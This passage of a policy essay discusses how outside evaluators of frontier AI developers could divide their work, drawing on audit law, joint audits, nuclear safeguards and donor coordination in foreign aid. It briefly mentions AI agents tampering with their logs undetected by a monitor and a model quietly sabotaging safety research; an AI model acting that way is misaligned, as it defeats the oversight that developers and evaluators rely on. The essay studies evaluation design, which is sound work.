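A developer has good reasons to divide the work among evaluators itself. It knows which training run is the largest, which monitoring system is new and where the records are. It can stop two evaluators from asking the same engineer the same questions. It already holds all the confidential material, so no additional organisation has to receive any in order to assign the work.

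The drawback is that the company being evaluated decides what its evaluators examine. OpenAI, for example, chose the four claims that Apollo is assessing. A developer that knew its monitoring system was weak could ask one group to study the agents and another to study its pre-release tests, but ask nobody to study the monitoring system. Every report could then be accurate and complete within its scope without revealing the weakness.

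Even an honest developer that has overlooked a risk in its own work will probably overlook it again when it draws up questions for outside evaluators. The developer's knowledge of its systems helps with the risks it already recognises, but outsiders are most useful for the risks it has missed.

Developers can reduce the problem while still dividing the work themselves. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria, and to change the scope of their work as issues emerge, instead of validating the company's chosen approach. METR has some of this freedom at OpenAI, since it sets its own priorities within one training run. A developer could also set aside, say, a fifth of each engagement for questions the evaluator chooses, and publish a list of the proposals it turned down.

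### What the law requires

New laws regulate who may audit a developer and on what terms, but they mostly leave the developer in charge of dividing the work.

In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the act goes significantly beyond California's and New York's laws by requiring an annual independent audit. The requirement begins on 1 January 2028 and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

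The developer picks and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor must get all the material reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's requirements, which include following its own published safety framework.

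The Act refers to "a third party", but a developer could hire several auditors. The audit provisions contain no rules for dividing the work among them or comparing their findings. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, so the auditor could check whether the developer had used its evaluators as promised. That would bring the auditor closer to the role of a lead evaluator, but it would still judge compliance with the law rather than combine the evaluators' findings into a view of the risk.

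Illinois may not have complete information either. Its emergency management agency will receive regular summaries of risks from developers' internal use of their models, and reports of serious incidents. But the Act entitles the agency and the attorney general only to a redacted copy of the audit report. The developer must keep the unredacted copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

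Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts a shortage of qualified auditors, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and AI researchers may lack audit experience or independence. The firm advises developers to start looking for auditors now. It also reports maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue could easily afford.

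California's SB 813, which the governor approved on 9 September 2026, gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" (final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). The law expressly does not require any developer to hire one. A designated organisation must report each year on its methods, funding and governance, but it need not send the state its findings about particular developers, so the agency will not collect those findings centrally.

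From January 2029, the companion law, AB 1405, requires auditors to join a public register before selling or conducting any audit it covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors must avoid conflicts of interest and may not seek a job with a company while auditing it. The public can report misconduct. The register should make it harder for a developer to hire an unsuitable auditor, but it does not affect whether two suitable auditors examine the same thing.

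The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for external evaluation of the riskiest models. Signing the code is voluntary, and each signatory finds and appoints its own evaluators.

Lawmakers have paid more attention to duplication between authorities than between evaluators. Under SB 813, the California agency must accept, where practicable, audits that a company has already undergone to meet substantially similar requirements. Illinois will let a developer comply with a federal regime instead of the state's if the federal rules are at least substantially equivalent and include independent audits. Both provisions are forms of reliance, and both sensibly require a close match. The Illinois provision will remain unused until a suitable federal regime exists.

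### Two auditors who sign one opinion

In a joint audit, two firms divide the work on one company's accounts and sign a single opinion. France has required joint audits since 1966. Denmark had a similar rule but abolished it in 2005. The European Commission raised the idea for the whole EU in 2010, partly to reduce the dominance of the four biggest accounting firms, but the EU's 2014 audit reform did not make joint audits compulsory.

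The main attraction of a joint audit is that two auditors may notice more than one and be harder to pressure. If one resigns or goes out of business, the other already knows the company. But each can leave work to the other. *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2014) uses a mathematical model to show that pairing a big firm with a small one may produce less precise evidence than a single audit, because it encourages free riding. The Commission had proposed almost exactly that pairing, with one of the big four working alongside a smaller firm.

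A simpler example shows how free riding can arise. Suppose an auditor must pay $1 million in damages if it misses a serious error. Each week of work costs $20,000 and halves the chance of missing the error, which starts at 100%. An auditor working alone will stop after five weeks, because the fifth week cuts the chance from 6.25% to about 3.1% and saves an expected $31,250, but a sixth would save only about $15,600, less than the week's cost.

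Suppose two auditors share the damages equally. A fifth week of work still reduces the expected damages by $31,250, but the auditor who does it gets only half the benefit, about $15,600, and pays the full $20,000. They therefore stop after four weeks in total, and the chance of missing the error is 6.25%, twice as high as with one auditor.

Researchers have studied joint audits extensively, but the evidence that a second auditor improves company accounts is mixed, and the natural comparisons are hard to interpret. French companies differ from British or German ones in other ways besides the number of auditors. Denmark's abolition of mandatory joint audits allows a comparison within one country, but listed companies across the EU had to adopt new international accounting standards in the same year, which could also have changed both fees and the quality of accounts. Companies that choose joint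 audits without being required to may already be unusually careful. The cost is easier to predict, since both firms have to learn the business and coordinate with each other.

The model's assumptions fit AI evaluators only loosely. METR and Apollo have little to fear from the kind of lawsuits accountants face, and many of their researchers took the job because they worry about AI. But they also have many other things to do. If METR and a new, much smaller evaluator signed a joint opinion on OpenAI, readers would trust it mainly because of METR, and the newcomer might reasonably assume that METR had checked anything difficult. The newcomer would be less tempted to rely on METR if the report stated which organisation did which part, or if each evaluator checked a sample of the other's work before signing.

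A joint opinion can also hide disagreement, because two evaluators who must agree on one text may settle on vague wording. Joint signatures are therefore a poor choice when the aim is replication. They seem better suited to bringing a second organisation into a field where very few can do the work.

### Two inspectorates at one plant

Two inspectors can share most of the labour and still reach separate conclusions. Nuclear inspectors in Europe have done this since the 1990s.

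Two organisations check that nuclear material does not go missing from civilian plants in the EU: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which works worldwide, and Euratom, the European Community's own inspectorate. In the 1970s, they agreed to cooperate and avoid unnecessary duplication. In practice, IAEA staff either watched Euratom's inspectors work or inspected alongside them.

This used a lot of staff. Thorstensen and Chitumbo report in *Safeguards in the European Union* that the IAEA alone spent 450 person-days a year at one plant that made uranium fuel. The IAEA took more than 300 samples for analysis in 1990, and Euratom presumably took at least as many, though about half the combined total would have been enough. Each organisation was also developing its own video surveillance system.

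In April 1992, the two organisations signed the New Partnership Approach. They agreed to share:

- inspection plans, procedures and instruments
- laboratories for analysing samples
- research and the training of inspectors
- individual tasks, under the principle of "one job, one person", with quality controls so that both could use the result

Each organization drew its own conclusions. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, told the agency's board that arrangements "tantamount to a delegation of our safeguards tasks" would be unacceptable. The IAEA insisted on access to all the information it needed to satisfy its own criteria.

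Each ordinary reactor, for example, gets one full check of its inventory a year and three interim inspections, which a single inspector from either organisation can carry out. A Euratom inspector may install and remove the sealed surveillance cameras. The seals are designed to reveal tampering, and an attached device records where the camera has been. Staff from both organisations then review the results together in Luxembourg. The IAEA can therefore skip a trip without relying solely on Euratom's account of what happened at the reactor.

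Thorstensen and Chitumbo give these figures for the IAEA's inspection effort:

| Site | Person-days a year before | Person-days a year after |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium fuel plant in Germany | 450 | 65 |
| First mixed-oxide fuel plant | About 650 | 330 |
| Second mixed-oxide fuel plant | About 410 | 290 |
| All sites in the countries covered | About 3,000 | About 1,200 |

Sharing the work accounts for only part of the 60% fall in the total. It also reflects the shutdown of two large facilities and the fact that the first mixed-oxide plant was not fully operating. Some of the savings came from dropping inspections that the IAEA's own criteria had never required, which it could have done without a partner. The table counts only the IAEA's staff, so it can't show whether Euratom took on more of the work. Both authors were IAEA officials responsible for safeguards.

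Even so, the IAEA's effort at the German plant fell by 86%, which Thorstensen and Chitumbo attribute to fewer inspections and to sending one inspector to the interim ones. They also list benefits for plant operators, including less intrusion and fewer conflicting demands from the two inspectorates.

AI evaluators could copy much of this. Apollo and METR could interview an OpenAI engineer together and then write separate conclusions. This would halve the demands on the few specialists with the least time to spare. One evaluator could run an agreed set of tasks on an unreleased model while software recorded every transcript in a log that nobody could alter undetected. The other could analyse the log without access to the model. Each should also run some tests of its own, in case the shared tasks were badly chosen.

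The nuclear inspectors had advantages that AI evaluators lack. Their treaties gave them a right of entry, and they could count and weigh the material they were looking for. Most importantly, the IAEA had written criteria for what an inspection must establish, so it could tell which visits were unnecessary. Nobody has comparable criteria for judging whether a model is deceptive. The partnership also took time, even between two permanent public bodies, and several types of facility had yet to join in 1995, three years after the agreement.

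### A lead evaluator with specialists

A lead evaluator would sign the main contract with the developer, decide what needed examining, and bring in specialists for what it couldn't do itself. It would then write the overall conclusion and take responsibility for it. A multinational's lead financial auditor often works this way, using other firms to check foreign subsidiaries. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia for AI audits where no single organisation has all the expertise.

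Having a lead evaluator would work well in the case where agents tampered with their logs and the monitor missed it. The lead could tell both specialists to define log tampering the same way, then have the agents' real tampering run through the monitor. This arrangement would also save set-up time, because a specialist such as SecureBio could work on biological risks under the lead's contract.

But the lead would gain much of the control that the developer has now. Specialists who wanted more work would have a reason to please the lead, which could also leave an awkward finding out of the summary. Specialists should therefore keep the right to publish their own conclusions, including any disagreement with the lead. The lead must also know enough biology, for example, to notice when SecureBio's evidence doesn't support its claim. Otherwise the lead can only repeat the specialist's opinion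 under its own better-known name.

Choosing a lead evaluator is also difficult. METR is an obvious candidate because it has broad experience and no income from developers. But it has fewer than 50 employees, and if it led the work at both OpenAI and Anthropic, its blind spots would affect most of what the public learned about the two companies. Rotating the role would help once several organisations were capable of leading.

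The developer would have to accept the specialists the lead chose, or at least give reasons for refusing one. If it could veto any of them without explanation, it would still control who examined what.

### A public body as hub

A public hub would assign evaluations, receive the full results and tell other authorities what it had learned. Government institutes already have some of what such a hub would need.

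The American and British institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet together before its release in 2024, dividing the work and publishing one report. They have since taken on different roles. The British institute does some of the most thorough work on safeguards, including those of GPT-5.5. The American institute, CAISI, concentrates on national security. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), its voluntary agreements with developers cover pre-release tests focused on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* names five companies that had already submitted models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft.

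An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave more American government agencies a role, with instructions to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and CAISI's parent agency, NIST. Developers may now give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). Another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), notes that the NSA will administer classified benchmarks. With at least four agencies involved, the government may need to appoint a coordinator for them before it can coordinate other evaluators.

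Unlike any private evaluator, a government knows what foreign hackers and weapons programmes are attempting, and it can compare models from competing developers without working for any of them. Classified benchmarks should also be hard for developers to train on. But secrecy makes a government less useful as a coordinator. If the NSA used a classified test to find a weakness in a model, it might be unable to tell METR or Apollo where to look, and the public might learn only that a review had taken place.

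A hub's biggest advantage is coverage. Suppose eight evaluators each pick one of eight risks at random. The chance that nobody picks a given risk is (7/8)⁸, or about 34%, so on average nearly three of the eight go unexamined. Real evaluators probably miss more, because they favour the same few risks. A hub could assign one evaluator to each risk.

It could do this only for the risks on its list. If a ninth risk is missing, nobody will examine it, whereas evaluators left to themselves might have found it by accident. For example, a hub with CAISI's focus on cyber attacks and weapons might give little attention to a model that quietly sabotages its developer's safety research. The hub could guard against this by leaving perhaps a quarter of evaluators' time unassigned.

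Capture is the other danger. A government may want its country's AI companies to beat foreign ones, or may favour a company whose executives support it. While participation is voluntary, the hub also depends on developers' goodwill, much as private evaluators do. Legal powers to demand access would reduce that dependence but not the political pressure. The safest course is to let private evaluators keep publishing their own reports, so that they could still reveal a serious finding if the hub overlooked or buried it.

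### A consortium of developers and evaluators

In 2023, Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed an international consortium whose members would include AI developers and outside evaluators. They argued that the existing system had too few kinds of evaluator, allocated effort badly and made knowledge hard to share. They also feared a race to the bottom. The consortium would decide which evaluations mattered most, delegate them and accredit the organisations that carried them out.

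One argument for a consortium is that it would reduce the number of relationships, much as a pooled fund reduces the number of payment contracts. If five developers, eight evaluators and four regulators each deal with every organisation in the other two groups, they have 92 relationships to maintain. If they each deal only with the consortium, they have 17. In practice the reduction would be smaller, since an evaluator embedded at OpenAI would still have to deal with OpenAI directly.

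The consortium was also meant to help coordinate the response when an evaluation revealed a serious risk. That could be valuable in an emergency, but it is a much broader role than dividing up tests. Competitors who agreed to delay their models would also risk breaking competition law.

The consortium's main strength and main weakness both come from its membership. Developers that helped design it might be more willing to open their systems to the evaluators it chose. It could also operate across borders, which a national institute can do only with other governments' help. But developers would have a say in who examined them, and evaluators could vote to divide the profitable work among themselves and set accreditation rules that kept out newcomers. Neither group should vote on assignments it stands to gain from. Developers could still advise on where the relevant records are and how long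 a test is likely to take.

In a consortium, it is also unclear who would take the blame for a missed risk. The developer could blame the evaluator, the evaluator could blame the committee that set its task, and the committee could blame the members that approved its priorities. By contrast, a lead evaluator has its name on the report, and a government institute answers to ministers or legislators. Naming a director with the power to assign work and a duty to publish an overall assessment would make it harder for a consortium's participants to shift blame.

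Gruetzemacher and colleagues planned to consult interested parties, hold workshops, raise money and then set up the consortium. Three years later, no body with the consortium's proposed powers is known to exist. Neither the Frontier Model Forum nor the AI Evaluator Forum is known to assign evaluations.

The two forums could start with a shared register of planned work. Each entry would name the developer, the risk, the type of system and the expected dates, so an evaluator could see, for example, that three others were already studying deception and nobody was studying the monitor. Some evaluations are too sensitive to list in advance, and at METR even the timing of a test can be confidential. But OpenAI and Anthropic announced most of their autumn 2026 engagements before the work was finished, and a register could have included those without revealing anything new.

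## Donor coordination in foreign aid

A poor country may receive aid from dozens of governments, development banks, UN agencies and charities at once. Each sends its own visitors, asks for its own reports and keeps its own accounts, and the same few officials have to deal with all of them. This division of one country's aid among many donors, each with its own projects and rules, is called donor fragmentation. Donors have been trying pooled money, common procedures and an agreed division of labour for more than 20 years, long enough to see how well these remedies work.

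Foreign aid has become much more fragmented. In 1960 the average donor government supported fewer than 20 countries, while many now support more than 100. In 1995 the average recipient had nine donor governments from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. By 2013 it had 19, or 30 counting multilateral donors such as the World Bank, which many governments fund together.

### Missions, reports and projects

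The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP, 2003) counted 25 donor governments, some 22 multilateral agencies and nearly 400 international charities and other NGOs working in Vietnam. Their procedures and rules for releasing money differed substantially. *Proliferation and fragmentation* (Acharya, Fuzzo de Lima and Moore, 2006) gives slightly lower counts for 2002 and adds that these donors were running over 8,000 projects, about one for every 9,000 Vietnamese.

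According to the OECD's 2008 survey, donors' staff made more than 14,000 visits, known as missions, to 54 recipient countries in 2007, an average of about 260 per country. Vietnam received 752, or three per working day.

Tanzania's government was poorer and depended much more on aid than Vietnam's, which could at least spread the work over a large civil service. Harrison and Mulley (2007) report in *Tanzania* that more than 50 official donor agencies worked there and that aid in 2004 equaled around 40% of government spending. It covered 80% of the development budget, which pays for new investment.

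According to a much-repeated statistic, Tanzanian officials wrote 2,400 reports for donors every quarter in the 1990s and held 1,000 meetings a year. William Easterly, an economist and well-known critic of aid, puts the number of reports at 2,400 a year. Tanzania had an estimated 1,500 donor projects by the mid-1990s, so either figure is possible, but the fourfold difference suggests that nobody kept a careful count.

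Even an accurate count of missions would be a poor measure of the burden on the recipient government, because a mission may be two people who stay for an afternoon or a team of 15 who stay for three weeks and want to see the minister.

### Measuring fragmentation

Most studies measure fragmentation with a concentration index. If donors provide shares s₁, s₂ and so on of a country's aid, its fragmentation is

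F = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

The donor fragmentation index is the chance that two dollars of aid, picked at random, come from different donors. It is 0 when one donor gives everything and approaches 1 when many donors each give a little.

| How donors divide the aid | Number of donors | Fragmentation |
|---|---|---|
| One gives everything | 1 | 0 |
| One gives 70%, three give 10% each | 4 | 0.48 |
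| One gives 70%, thirty give 1% each | 31 | 0.51 |
| Four give 25% each | 4 | 0.75 |
| Ten give 10% each | 10 | 0.90 |

A country with 31 donors can score much lower on the fragmentation index than one with four. The index is a good measure if the main problem is that no donor has a large enough stake to take the lead, but a bad one if it is the number of visitors, because a donor that gives 1% of the aid may send as many missions as one that gives 25%. Two studies can reach different conclusions about whether fragmentation does harm simply because one uses the index and the other counts donors.

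Researchers also distinguish fragmentation from proliferation, in which one donor spreads its aid over many countries. Acharya and colleagues measured both, and the earlier version of their paper, *Aid proliferation* (2004), reports that the donors who spread their aid most thinly were especially likely to give to the countries that suffered most from fragmentation. If so, a few donors could help the worst-affected countries considerably by spreading their aid over fewer countries.

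### How having many donors could make aid worse

The most familiar complaint concerns transaction costs. Bourguignon and Platteau, in *The Hard Challenge of Aid Coordination* (2015), find these costs at every step, from exploratory missions and negotiations to delivery, monitoring, follow-up and evaluation. Each donor bears them separately, and so does the recipient. Many depend little on project size. For example, a $1 million clinic may need as many meetings as a $10 million hospital.

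Donors would avoid some of this work if each gave aid to fewer countries. If 20 donors each support the same 60 countries, they have 1,200 relationships to maintain. If each donor drops half of its countries and doubles its aid to the rest, they have 600, and with a little planning no country loses any money.

A less obvious problem is that donors hire away the people who run the government. The World Bank's 1998 report *Assessing Aid* describes an extreme case. One of the Bank's own agricultural projects in Kenya paid local staff $3,000 to $6,000 a month, when a senior economist in the civil service earned about $250. This drew good staff away from the ministries that had to keep Kenya running after the project ended.

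Knack and Rahman (2007) explain in *Donor Fragmentation and Bureaucratic Quality in Aid Recipients* why this is worse when each donor is small. An example with invented numbers illustrates their reasoning. A donor is considering hiring a ministry's best engineer. She would add $100,000 to the value of the donor's project, but the ministry would run everything else worse without her, which would cost $400,000 spread over all the aid projects in the country. A donor with 10% of those projects bears only $40,000 of the loss, so it hires her, while a donor with half of them would bear $200,000 and does not. The small donor would also decide not to hire her if it cared about the other donors' losses at least a sixth as much as its own.

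For the same reason, responsibility for the overall result is weak when there are many donors. A donor that provides most of the money for a country's schools can be expected to explain why children still can't read. If 15 donors each fund a few schools, each can show that it built its classrooms, and none has to explain why the country's literacy rate hasn't changed. A small donor also has less to lose by putting its own interests first. Knack and Smets (2013) found that donors with a larger share of a country's aid tied less of it, so they less often required the recipient to spend the money on companies from the donor's country.

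### How large are the costs?

Estimates of aid's transaction costs are poor. Acharya and colleagues argue that aid underperforms because it flows through too many channels, but they write of the transaction costs behind this claim that "no one has ever measured them," and they are not sure that anyone could. A preliminary study by Sida, the Swedish aid agency, similarly found that the costs of searching for partners, negotiating, and following up in its own work were real but difficult to define and quantify.

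Bigsten and Tengstam (2015), in *International Coordination and the Effectiveness of Aid*, made one of the few serious attempts to estimate the gains from donor coordination. Using the administrative costs that donors report, they estimated that donors would save billions of dollars a year by supporting fewer countries and putting more of their money into broad programmes instead of separate projects. They expected a larger gain from moving aid to the countries where it would reduce poverty most, but that would require donors to give up much of their political control over who gets it.

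Another calculation covered only specialisation, in which each donor government gives the same total to fewer countries. The possible saving in administration was up to $2 billion a year, or under 2% of official aid at the time. Official aid was then around $130 billion a year, and a saving of this size would not make a failing aid programme effective.

Both calculations could easily be too low. Donors' administrative budgets cover more than transaction costs and may leave out some of those costs. More importantly, neither calculation counts the time of officials in recipient countries, whose time is scarcest and who were the original reason for concern. Even with their salaries added, the totals could still be too low. If the only person in a health ministry who understands the vaccine budget spends a week with visitors, the ministry could lose much more than her pay for that week.

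### Studies that find harm

Knack and Rahman tested their theory with data on aid recipients from 1982 to 2001. They compared changes in bureaucratic quality, as measured by an index from a commercial guide to country risk, between countries with more and less fragmented aid. Quality tended to decline in countries that had many donors with small shares, as the theory predicts.

This is the most influential evidence against fragmentation, but it has weaknesses. The index of bureaucratic quality reflects the opinions of people who advise investors, and an investor's idea of a good bureaucracy may differ from a citizen's. Cause and effect could also run the other way. As a government deteriorates, its largest donor may cut back and leave many smaller donors, which would raise the index of fragmentation. The study also measures the quality of the bureaucracy and not donors' hiring of its staff,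 so poaching is only one possible explanation.

Wright, Child and Xiao, in *Aid Fragmentation and Corruption*, use data on individual projects in Afghanistan. They find that aid significantly reduced corruption where a single donor delivered it, but could make corruption worse where several donors worked in the same place. The study links the problem to infrastructure and physical goods, which are prone to waste and theft. For example, a contractor can try to sell the same load of cement to two donors if they never compare invoices.

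Wartime Afghanistan was not a typical recipient, since it received huge sums from armies as well as aid agencies. But the comparison is within one country, so differences between countries can't explain the result, though they might explain Knack and Rahman's.

### Studies that find benefits

Having several donors may also help a country. *Could donor proliferation lead to better aid?* points out that people are better off in most areas of life when there is experimentation and a variety of approaches. Aid could benefit similarly as traditional donors are joined by specialist funds, private foundations and new donors such as China and Brazil. A single donor with a bad theory of education can impose it on a whole country, but a minister with five donors can hear objections and turn one donor down.

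Han and Koenig-Archibugi (2015), in *Aid fragmentation or aid pluralism?*, weighed this advantage against the costs and expected countries with a moderate number of donors to do better than those with few or many. In an invented example of this tradeoff, each donor has a 25% chance of bringing the idea that a country's health service needs. The chance that at least one donor brings it rises from 25% with one donor to about 44% with two, 58% with three, 68% with four and 76% with five. If the staff time spent dealing with each donor lowers the chance of success by nine percentage points, the fourth donor is barely worth having and the fifth is not.

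Han and Koenig-Archibugi compared the number of health aid donors with child survival in developing countries between 1990 and 2010. They used the generalised method of moments, a statistical technique that tries to separate the effect of donors on survival from the effect of survival on donors, usually by using earlier values of both. Countries with a moderate number of donors did best.

The result is plausible, but a minister couldn't use it to decide how many donors to aim for. The best number presumably depends on how much aid a country gets, how many capable officials it has and how different the donors are. Ten donors who all follow the World Bank's advice offer less variety than three who disagree. The technique also relies on assumptions that are hard to check, and its results can be sensitive to how the researcher sets it up.

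*Harmony or Cacophony?* (2024) found that more fragmented aid appeared to promote child survival and improve governance across 152 countries. But within Sierra Leone and Nigeria, places with more donors had worse health outcomes, though governance was still better.

Perhaps donors compete for the same nurses in a single district, a harm that doesn't show up in national averages. But donors also choose where to work. They may prefer countries with competent governments, which would make fragmentation look beneficial when countries are compared. If they then send their money to the sickest districts in those countries, fragmentation would look harmful when districts are compared. In that case, neither pattern would be strong evidence of what donors cause.

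Gehring, Michaelowa, Dreher and Spörri (2017) examined these contradictions in *Aid Fragmentation and Effectiveness: What Do We Really Know?* They looked separately at the possible effects on economic growth, bureaucratic quality and social services such as education. They also distinguished between kinds of fragmentation, such as having many donors and lacking a leading one. The effects varied with the measure, the sector and the type of country. An article about the paper on the research blog GlobalDev describes the evidence of harm from fragmentation as partial and weak.

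The article also reports that officials in Burkina Faso found a large number of donors a burden, while officials in Vietnam found it useful in several ways. For example, the Vietnamese officials learned how to deal with each donor and could use this later in negotiations over trade and investment. Vietnam was the country with three missions per working day, so a government with enough staff and a clear idea of what it wants may be able to handle a number of visitors that could overwhelm a weaker state.

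Together, the studies don't support a general rule that fewer donors are better. The case against fragmentation seems strongest where governments have few trained officials, where donors can hire them away, and where projects involve a lot of construction and equipment. It is weak where a capable government can choose among donors.

### The Paris Declaration

In March 2005, more than 100 governments and international organisations endorsed the Paris Declaration on Aid Effectiveness. Recipients agreed to set their own strategies, and donors agreed to support those strategies, use the recipients' systems and coordinate with each other. Both sides agreed to manage aid for results and to answer to one another for their commitments.

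The declaration was unusual in setting 13 measurable targets for 2010, most of them for donors. The OECD tracked them through surveys and published the final results in *Aid Effectiveness 2005–10* (2011). Together, donors and recipients had met one of the 13 targets. The table shows the targets most relevant to coordination.

| Measure | Target for 2010 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance coordinated with the country's own programmes | 50% | 57% |
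| Aid to governments that used their own financial systems | 55% | 48% |
| Aid through common programmes | 66% | 45% |
| Missions that donors carried out jointly | 40% | 19% |
| Studies of the country that donors carried out jointly | 66% | 43% |
| Aid that arrived in the year planned and that the government recorded | 71% | 43% |
| Separate units set up to run donors' projects | 565 | 1,158 |

The one success is unimpressive because donors were already just short of that target when they set it. The result for missions is more revealing, because travelling together requires no change to anyone's laws or accounts, yet four out of five missions were still separate five years later.

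Donors made progress in some areas. They closed or merged roughly a third of the about 1,700 separate project units that existed in 2005. These units are small offices outside the ministry that usually pay better, which is why much of the poaching of ministry staff happens there.

Wood and colleagues (2011) led an independent evaluation of the declaration, which drew on studies in 22 recipient countries. They found that recipients had generally done more than donors to keep their promises, and that the overall burden of managing aid had not fallen as hoped. In some countries coordination had become a burden because donors had added working groups and joint reviews but kept their own procedures.

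The declaration called for donors to coordinate but included no penalty for those that didn't. A donor that ignored it only got a poor score in an OECD report that few voters would read.

### Dividing countries and sectors

The European Union's voluntary code of conduct from 2007 called for each EU donor to concentrate on no more than three sectors in any country, and for only three to five EU donors to be active in each sector. A donor that left a sector could delegate its money to a lead donor that stayed.

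Klingebiel, Negre and Morazán (2017), in *Costs, benefits and the political economy of aid coordination*, conclude that neither the member states nor the European institutions consistently followed a clear principle of coordination, despite a broad consensus that transaction costs should fall. They add that recipient countries did not always push for more coordination either. A finance minister who depends on one united group of donors has no one else to ask if the group refuses a request, so some duplication may seem worth accepting to keep a second option.

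Donors can also specialise by country without consulting each other, but this may leave gaps. Sweden decided in 2007 to cut its list of partner countries by about half, and other European donors were making similar choices. Each decision may have made sense for the donor, but Sweden, Denmark and Britain all wound down their programmes in Nicaragua within a few years.

### Pooled funds and sector-wide programmes

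In a sector-wide programme, the government writes a single plan and budget for a whole sector, such as health, and donors agree to support that plan instead of their own projects. Some donors may pay into a pooled fund, often called a basket, which the ministry spends under one set of rules. The ministry then writes one set of reports, hosts one joint review a year and may need only one audit for all the contributors. General budget support goes further, as donors pay into the government's treasury, where the money mixes with taxes.

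In principle, pooling aid can greatly reduce paperwork. A recipient with ten donors who each require a quarterly report must write 40 reports a year, but only four if the donors pool their money in a basket fund and accept a shared quarterly report.

In *Do Health Sector-Wide Approaches Achieve Results?* (2009), Vaillancourt examined programmes in six countries for the World Bank's evaluation group. The programmes had generally improved coordination and strengthened the government's leadership of the health sector, but their effects on health were mixed. They were also supposed to reduce transaction costs, but hardly anyone had tracked those costs, so it was impossible to say whether they had fallen.

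IDD and Associates (2006) found mixed results in a joint evaluation of general budget support, which covered seven countries from 1994 to 2004. Budget support made aid easier to spend because ministries could follow their own procedures. But it also required long, high-level negotiations with donors, who wanted to discuss all of the government's policy because they were now helping to fund all of it. This shifted work from the officials who ran projects to ministers and senior staff. The evaluation could not establish how much the aid had reduced poverty, which is hard to do for any money that is pooled in a national budget.

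Pooled aid can also stop all at once. Tanzania was among the most enthusiastic adopters of pooling, and many of its donors agreed within a fairly short time to follow the government's own anti-poverty strategy and to use budget support (Wohlgemuth 2006, written for the European think tank ECDPM). In 2014, amid allegations that officials had helped to take money from an account at the central bank, donors withheld nearly $500 million of that support. They had good reason to want an investigation, but ten separate projects would probably not all have stopped in the same month, and schools and clinics unconnected to the scandal depended on the same budget.

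Coordination makes donors' threats more credible. A government can ignore one donor's demand for an audit if the other nine will keep paying, but not if all ten will stop. Bourguignon and Platteau list better governance and lower costs among the expected gains from coordination. But better governance depends on the donors being right, and a united group can also force a bad policy on a country that has no other source of aid.

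### Why donors kept separate systems

Donors knew what they had promised in Paris but mostly didn't do it. Separate systems serve several purposes that matter to the people who run aid agencies, so ignorance or laziness can't fully explain the failure.

Visibility is probably the simplest reason donors run their own programmes instead of pooling their money. A minister can show voters photographs of herself opening a hospital with her country's flag on it, but she has little to show them if her country funded 4% of a health ministry's budget. A separate programme may also get a donor's ambassador into meetings that a contribution to a common fund would not.

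Donors also answer to their own parliaments and auditors. If money disappears from a pooled fund, a British or Swedish minister has to explain why officials in another country were in charge of it, and having followed the agreed common procedure is a weak defence. Separate accounts let an agency trace every payment, although the tracing can cost more than the money that would otherwise be stolen.

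Distrust of recipients, which is sometimes justified, adds to this. A donor that thinks a ministry is corrupt will not want to use its accounts. But a ministry that all its donors bypass gets little practice in managing money and loses its best accountants to the donors' projects, so its systems may never become good enough to trust. Donors could break this cycle by accepting some losses while the ministry learns, but the politician who approves this will take the blame for the losses, and a successor may get the credit for the improvement.

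Some donors may do better without coordination. *Competitive Proliferation of Aid Projects*, a working paper from the Center for Global Development, models donors who compete for a recipient's limited capacity to manage projects. Too many projects make aid less effective overall, but the smallest donors can still gain from the excess if they care only about their own projects, which discourages them from joining an agreement to limit the number. They gain for a reason similar to Knack and Rahman's: when a small donor adds a project, most of the officials' time it uses is taken from other donors' projects.

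If this is right, an appeal to the common good will persuade large donors before small ones, because large donors bear most of the damage from crowding. Yet small donors add the most missions and reports relative to the money they bring. A large donor could offer to manage a small donor's money, but the small donor would then lose its visibility, its seat at meetings and much of its reason for having an aid programme in that country.

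### After Paris

Donors and recipients met again in Accra in 2008 and in Busan in 2011, where they set up a looser Global Partnership for Effective Development Co-operation. According to the Partnership's 2019 progress report, the share of aid that used recipients' financial systems rose from 45% in 2010 to 53% in 2018. But a combined measure of how far donors' new projects drew on recipients' objectives, indicators and data fell from 64% in 2016 to 57% in 2018. In health aid, donors had made progress on joint assessments of national strategies by 2014, but they used national financial procedures less and gave countries less certainty about funding for the next three years.

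The most recent official assessments are mainly about cuts. In April 2025 the OECD reported that official aid had fallen by 7.1% in real terms in 2024, to about $212 billion. Its report *Cuts in official development assistance* (2025) projected a further fall of 9% to 17% for 2025, as the largest donors all reduced their budgets. The United States, until then the largest donor, closed its aid agency as a separate organisation in July 2025. At a UN conference in Seville the same summer, governments again endorsed coordination led by recipient countries, with national platforms where donors would support a country's own plan.

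Aid cuts can increase fragmentation even when they reduce the number of donors. If one donor gives half of a country's aid and five others give 10% each, fragmentation is 0.70. If the largest donor leaves, the remaining five each provide 20% of what is left, and fragmentation rises to 0.80. The country has fewer donor delegations to receive, but it has half as much money and no donor with a large enough share to feel responsible for the result.

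## Single audits for grant recipients, and how far the donor comparison holds

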